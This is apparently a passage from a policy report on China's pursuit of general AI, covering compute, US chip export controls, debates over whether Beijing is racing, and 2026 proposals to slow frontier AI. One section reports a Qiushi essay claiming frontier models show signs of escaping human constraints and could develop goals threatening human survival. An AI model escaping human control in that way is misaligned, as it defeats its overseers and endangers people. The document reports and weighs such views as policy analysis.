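Wuhan's alternative path uses a great deal of compute. Hannas and colleagues reported that the city's capacity was projected to reach 30 exaflops, or 30 quintillion calculations per second, in 2025. This was ambitious, since the whole province of Hubei had just over 10 exaflops in December 2024, according to the headline of the article they cited. If the projection refers to the 16-bit calculations usual in AI, it equals the capacity of about 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which date from 2022.

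Wuhan's projected computing capacity is large enough to train a model that compute-based rules would cover. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer using all of Wuhan's projected capacity at 40 percent efficiency would pass that threshold in about ten days. The city's AI Computing Center, which hosts CASIA's model Zidong Taichu, has 400 petaflops and would take about two years at the same efficiency.

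The software is not very different from Western software either. Zidong Taichu is a large model with a claimed 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Hannas and colleagues also cited a social simulator from Tsinghua University as a continuation of the Wuhan work. According to the Tsinghua paper's title, language models drive the simulated people.

But Wuhan also shows the limits of chip controls. Huawei helped to develop Zidong Taichu and presents the AI Computing Center as a success story on its Ascend AI chip website. A ban on Nvidia sales would not shut down such a centre, but the controls could still limit its growth because they also cover the equipment needed to make advanced chips.

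### Chip controls in late 2026

The case for the controls assumes that whoever has the most compute will reach general AI first. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives the reasoning: GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors to train, and by 2030 a single leading model might take millions.

American policy has not followed this logic consistently. President Trump adopted two policies that allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, called the loosening of chip controls the most worrying part of the administration's technology policy and warned that the administration might give up a long-term advantage for short-term stability.

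In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced Nvidia chips had still been able to rent time on them abroad. The new rule requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). Lawmakers were also asking whether officials had mishandled an investigation into diverted chips in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Chang had named both training elsewhere and third-party purchases as workarounds more than two years earlier.

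The best argument that the controls still work is that Chinese chips have not caught up. David Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that China's best AI chips were much less capable than America's and falling further behind, largely because of the controls. Chris McGuire, a former US official, similarly argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei could not catch Nvidia. China also trails in spending. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, planned to spend just over $53 billion in three years. Chan blamed limited capital as well as export controls, so the controls do not explain the whole gap.

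Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, told the newsletter AI Proem that the export controls had pushed China to improve the whole system, including memory, packaging and software, and not only the chips. These improvements may reduce China's disadvantage by getting more out of its compute, but they don't remove the need for it.

How much the controls matter therefore depends largely on whether language models and their extensions lead to general AI. Chan said that the United States would have the decisive advantage if compute and the race to AGI were all that mattered. The mathematical results of 2026 make it more likely that compute matters a great deal, which strengthens the case for the controls and weakens the January report's warning.

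### Values built into the machine

Zhu thinks his approach would also be safer. In his scheme, a general AI must handle unlimited tasks, set some of them for itself, and be "value-driven" rather than "data-driven", as language models are. Its values are digital guidelines for what is worth seeking, so they shape what it explores and learns as well as how it behaves. Developers of language models, by contrast, train them on data first and correct their behaviour afterwards, which Zhu believes is why people do not trust the models. BIGAI's test of general AI rates a system on five kinds of value, from elementary self-value to "group value".

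Even if values are built in earlier, somebody still has to specify the right ones, which is the hardest part of the problem. A system that sets its own tasks could act on a badly specified value in situations its designers never imagined. The January team criticised developers of language models for merely hoping that their corrections would carry over to new cases, but offered no evidence that Zhu's values would carry over any better.

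Chang and her co-authors worry more about whose values these would be. They think Zhu's approach appeals to China's leaders because it promises a powerful AI that would reinforce state ideology, "potentially forever". Hannas, whom Kuo (2024) interviewed alone in *China's National Power and Artificial Intelligence*, said he was most concerned that China's rulers would use AI to perpetuate their power under the guise of "safety". Matthew Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, likewise expected success to tie general AI to the Party-state's system of government.

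The worry is reasonable, but the direct evidence about Zhu's system is weak. In the passages the January team quoted, Zhu spoke of human values, the national economy and people's livelihood, and the team itself made the link to Party rule. By May, Hannas and colleagues were stating as fact that the AI in Wuhan was "imbued" with the Party's values, citing the January report. The danger is also not unique to alternative paths. China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" since 2023, and DeepSeek's chatbot avoids subjects that the Party forbids. Language models have proved easier to censor than the January team expected.

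### Should the United States fund the alternatives?

The January team called for public money partly because, it argued, companies with a stake in language models had made it harder for American academic researchers to pursue anything else. Public funding could support research on other approaches, some of which might lead to systems that are easier to understand or control. It would also train people to judge whether a Chinese claim about brain-inspired AI was serious, which monitoring requires.

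Success with alternative approaches could make AI much harder to govern, however. Governments can restrict and count compute because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are difficult to hide. If American researchers found a route to general AI that needed little compute, many more states and companies could follow it, and an agreement to slow development would be harder to verify. China would probably learn of the results quickly through its large system for collecting foreign science, which Hannas and Chang have documented. The reports recommend alternative approaches without discussing this risk.

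Refusing to fund research into low-compute methods would not prevent their discovery, since Chinese institutes are already looking for them. But progress in language models has weakened the argument that America needs a second route in case language models fail. There is still a good case for a modest programme to find out whether any low-compute method works, and how to control it, before anyone tries to build it at scale. A crash programme to beat China along every path would be much harder to justify, because it would speed up development of the methods that governments are least able to monitor.

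## Responses in 2025 and 2026: is China racing to general AI?

In 2025 several American commentators argued that Washington had misread Beijing, and that China was putting ordinary AI to work across its economy while American companies chased general AI. Chang's group replied in CSET's *China's Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) to op-eds by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre. The group agreed that China was ahead in spreading AI through society, but said that China had "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI".

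Chang and her co-authors think pursuing practical uses of AI is compatible with pursuing general AI. In the December 2025 report, Hannas and colleagues wrote that China was on course to enrich itself by integrating AI into the economy and to achieve general AI at the same time. A warehouse robot, for example, could earn money while gathering experience for a general AI to learn from. In their interview with Kuo on myths about Chinese AI, Chang and Hannas said that both countries were "talking the same endgame".

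### The case against a race

The best case for the opposite view was *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies frontier AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI. They argued that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think general AI was imminent, that the top leaders had not made it a national priority, and that it was unclear whether those leaders wanted it.

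Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that China's leaders plainly wanted economic growth. After Chinese companies released strong models in 2024, the government put more effort into its "AI+" programme, which promotes the use of AI throughout industry. They saw no sign of a Manhattan Project for general AI. In their view, the real race was between American companies, which invoked the threat of Chinese AGI when they lobbied against regulation. If they are right, the United States is taking risks to win a race that China hasn't entered, and is passing up a chance to cooperate on safety.

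Will Rinehart made a similar argument in *China's AI Strategy* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. His main evidence was the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI, where the official message was to "maintain an application-oriented approach". He also cited ChinaTalk's account of an annual meeting of China's legislature at which most delegates regarded AGI as a distant goal.

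Neither article mentions Chang or CSET. AI safety researchers have published very little that replies directly to her work. Ó hÉigeartaigh comes closest to doing so, but only because he reaches the opposite conclusion.

The two sides also draw on similar evidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported that Chinese advisers see current AI methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI, and the scientists in CSET's January 2025 report had similar doubts. CSET took those doubts as a reason for China to look for other routes, while Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke took them as a reason for it not to hurry. Both can be right, because "racing" can mean having the goal, spending heavily on it, acting urgently or being close to success.

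### Whether China has the goal

CSET's evidence is most useful on this question, though it shows more about scientists and institutes than about China's leaders. Better evidence about the leaders came in March 2026, when the 15th Five-Year Plan called for efforts to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence".

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab examined the passage in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, an article for ChinaTalk. Qian says the plan treats 通用人工智能 and general-purpose large models as separate tracks, so the term can no longer be read as just a name for versatile software. Qian thinks that reading was safe in 2017, which counts against CSET's claim that the plan of that year had already announced the goal of general AI.

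The Five-Year Plan also makes part of Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's argument out of date, because general AI is now an official aim. The aim is modest, since the plan uses the cautious verb "explore," and Qian notes that AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary.

Chinese leaders' call for applications at the Politburo session that Rinehart cited is a poor reason to think they had set general AI aside. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who is interested in general AI, briefed them at the same session. Qian describes him as thinking of AGI as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. The briefing does not prove that the leaders adopted his views.

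Johnson also concluded in autumn 2025 that Beijing was pursuing both general AI and wide adoption. In his account, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to apply breakthroughs on a large scale.

### How much China spends

Neither side has a reliable figure. Hannas and colleagues acknowledged in their Wuhan report that large models still receive a significant part of China's AI investment.

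Spending on robotics is harder to classify. Qian describes how local governments pay for training centres where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks. That money could count as research on general AI or as help for manufacturers facing a shrinking workforce. Qian thinks the state mostly has the workforce in mind.

Some of the spending has more to do with local politics than with either purpose. For *China's Diverging AI Path*, Stokols (2025) visited a Beijing district that had fitted road junctions with cameras and radar to guide self-driving cars. The equipment is expensive and adds little safety. A former planner for the technology company Baidu explained that the district wanted to subsidise the company but could not buy its cars, so it bought the software and computing equipment instead.

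China's lack of a Manhattan Project for general AI is a good argument against American commentators who assume it must have one. It does not refute CSET, because Chang and her co-authors describe many institutes and city programmes rather than a single crash project.

### How urgently China acts

The government's public behaviour suggests interest in general AI but little haste. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning it takes the idea seriously but has not reorganised policy around it. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says China should focus on using AI to solve practical problems, although the company once had an investment plan that assumed general AI by 2030. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, written by a participant in dialogues between Chinese and Western experts, describes China's official statements as more cautious than the American debate.

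The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) reached a similar conclusion in *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026). CNAS judged that general AI was rising on Beijing's list of priorities but was not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one.

Some Chinese companies seem to be in more of a hurry. Johnson quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who called AGI a certainty and named artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as the ultimate goal. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) quotes a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Liu expected AI to match his specialised programming within a year, and thought that other companies would build it even if he slowed down. The post shows that competitive pressure exists inside a leading Chinese laboratory,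 though one researcher's account cannot show how common the feeling is.

CSET's evidence reveals little about urgency, because declarations and paper counts don't show how fast anyone is moving. Qian also raises a problem that affects both sides. Many American laboratories expect to reach general AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Some Chinese developers are doing similar work without calling it that. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 neural network designs in two days. In February 2026, the company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code.

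Neither developer presented the work as recursive self-improvement, and MiniMax's Chinese peers regard it as a purely commercial company. An analyst who searches for declarations about general AI could easily miss both developers' work, as could a critic who takes the lack of declarations to mean that nothing is happening. Qian recommends tracking what Chinese systems can do, and in December 2025 the CSET team requested benchmarks for the same purpose.

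### How close China is

In 2024, when Kuo asked whether China could lead the world in AI by 2030, Chang answered that it was "plausible, even probable". She did not base this answer on the group's study of research papers, which cannot show how close China is.

The best evidence that China is close comes from language models. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, points to Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The model came fourth among 189 in tests by Artificial Analysis, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhou concludes that the gap with the United States is still narrowing. The rankings are real achievements, but the American models in Zhou's comparisons are older than GPT-6 Astra, and published rankings leave out unreleased American models.

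Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it still depends on scale. China is closest to the frontier in large language models, the route that CSET thought Western analysts focused on too exclusively. Nobody has shown that brain-inspired or embodied systems are near general AI. Compute may therefore limit China's progress for some time. Anthropic, which sells competing models and favours export controls, calls the democracies' lead in compute "substantial".

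### What specialists have done with the work

Stokols made the most direct use of CSET's research. He built on the Wuhan report to argue that China and the United States may develop different kinds of AI, with China's advantage lying in manufacturing and infrastructure. He traced China's interest in simulators and "city brains" to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and organisms, which Chinese leaders embraced in the 1980s as a tool of administration. Wuhan's social simulator could therefore plausibly be meant for administration, with no connection to general AI. But Stokols also repeated the claim that the AI was "imbued" with the Party's values, presenting the CSET team's inference to a new audience as a finding.

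The CNAS report overlaps more with CSET's recommendations than with its evidence. CNAS wants the United States to track the inputs to general AI and the performance of leading systems, which resembles a watchboard with better measures of capability. It recommends diplomatic channels with China, but it also advises Washington to rehearse intervening to stop China from building general AI and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Monitoring could support those plans as easily as it could support scientific cooperation.

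CNAS disagrees with Chang about what would happen after a country built general AI. It argues that the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, which might be expensive or might not work. An irreversible first-mover advantage is therefore less certain than Chang suggested in 2024, though CNAS's argument is weaker if the first system can rapidly design better ones.

### Beijing's warnings about AI

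In November 2026 Chinese officials began to speak more openly about the dangers of AI. On 3 November the state planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese outlet ifeng reported. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) under the byline Qing Yuan. Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival.

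According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay doesn't call for a slowdown. The warning fills only one sentence, and Qing gave much more space to deepfakes, cyberattacks, poor countries' lack of computing power and weak international rules.

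The essay partly supports both sides of the dispute. It supports Chang and Hannas because a Party journal that discusses an intelligence explosion is not treating advanced AI as an American fantasy. Qing's concern about losing control supports Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who had found strong interest within China in cooperating on risk. That concern is not evidence that China is racing, since a government can fear a technology without trying to build it first.

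Diplomacy has moved in the same direction. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but jacquesthibs notes that China's short record of the meeting adds little detail. The White House has also announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. If Beijing chose to use it, the hotline would address the CSET team's old fear that China would be slow to admit an accident.

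### Slowing down when China may not

The 2026 proposals to slow AI development were a practical test of CSET's 2023 advice, which warned against limits that bound only the United States and agreements that rested on trust. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI was improving itself too fast for safety work to keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Democracies would then coordinate limits among themselves and seek an agreement with authoritarian governments "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

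Amodei therefore shares CSET's objection to agreements based on trust. His domestic plan fits the 2023 advice less well. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined American legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. He did not make those limits conditional on China's agreement. He rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

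How much the United States can slow down alone depends on the length of its lead, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks is much too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, which probably requires a deal with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume it slowly if negotiations failed. This pause would be the one-sided limit that CSET warned about. The plan to resume reduces the danger, but the American government would have to recognise in time that the talks had failed.

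Evaluators embedded in a laboratory could see its methods as well as its hardware, so they could in principle notice a promising approach that used little compute, which chip counts would not reveal. But China would have to admit them, which the CSET team thought unlikely in 2022, and negotiators would have to know which laboratories to include. An agreement that covered only DeepSeek and other well-known companies would miss BIGAI, CASIA and the institutes in Wuhan. CSET's lists of institutions would help negotiators identify such laboratories.

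An agreement could be worth having even if it did not cover every route to general AI. Today's self-improving systems are built largely on language models, which need large computing centres. Limits on the largest training runs would therefore address the most immediate danger, though they would leave some low-compute research unchecked. While CSET's warning is a good reason to reject a pact that nobody can verify, it is a poor reason to reject one that inspectors can partly verify.

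Export controls are a harder obstacle. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping advanced chips from it, since the controls help preserve the lead that makes it possible to slow down. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry quickly rejected his September plan. Qing also listed export controls among the actions that destroy the trust needed for joint risk assessment. Some of this is bargaining, because Beijing would like the chips whether or not it signs an agreement. Even so, Washington may eventually have to decide whether to trade some access to chips for inspections.

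*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that by early December Amodei was willing to support a pause only if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China. Beijing's public proposals start with much more limited cooperation. A *Qiushi* follow-up of 27 November recommended first building trust through less sensitive work, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief.
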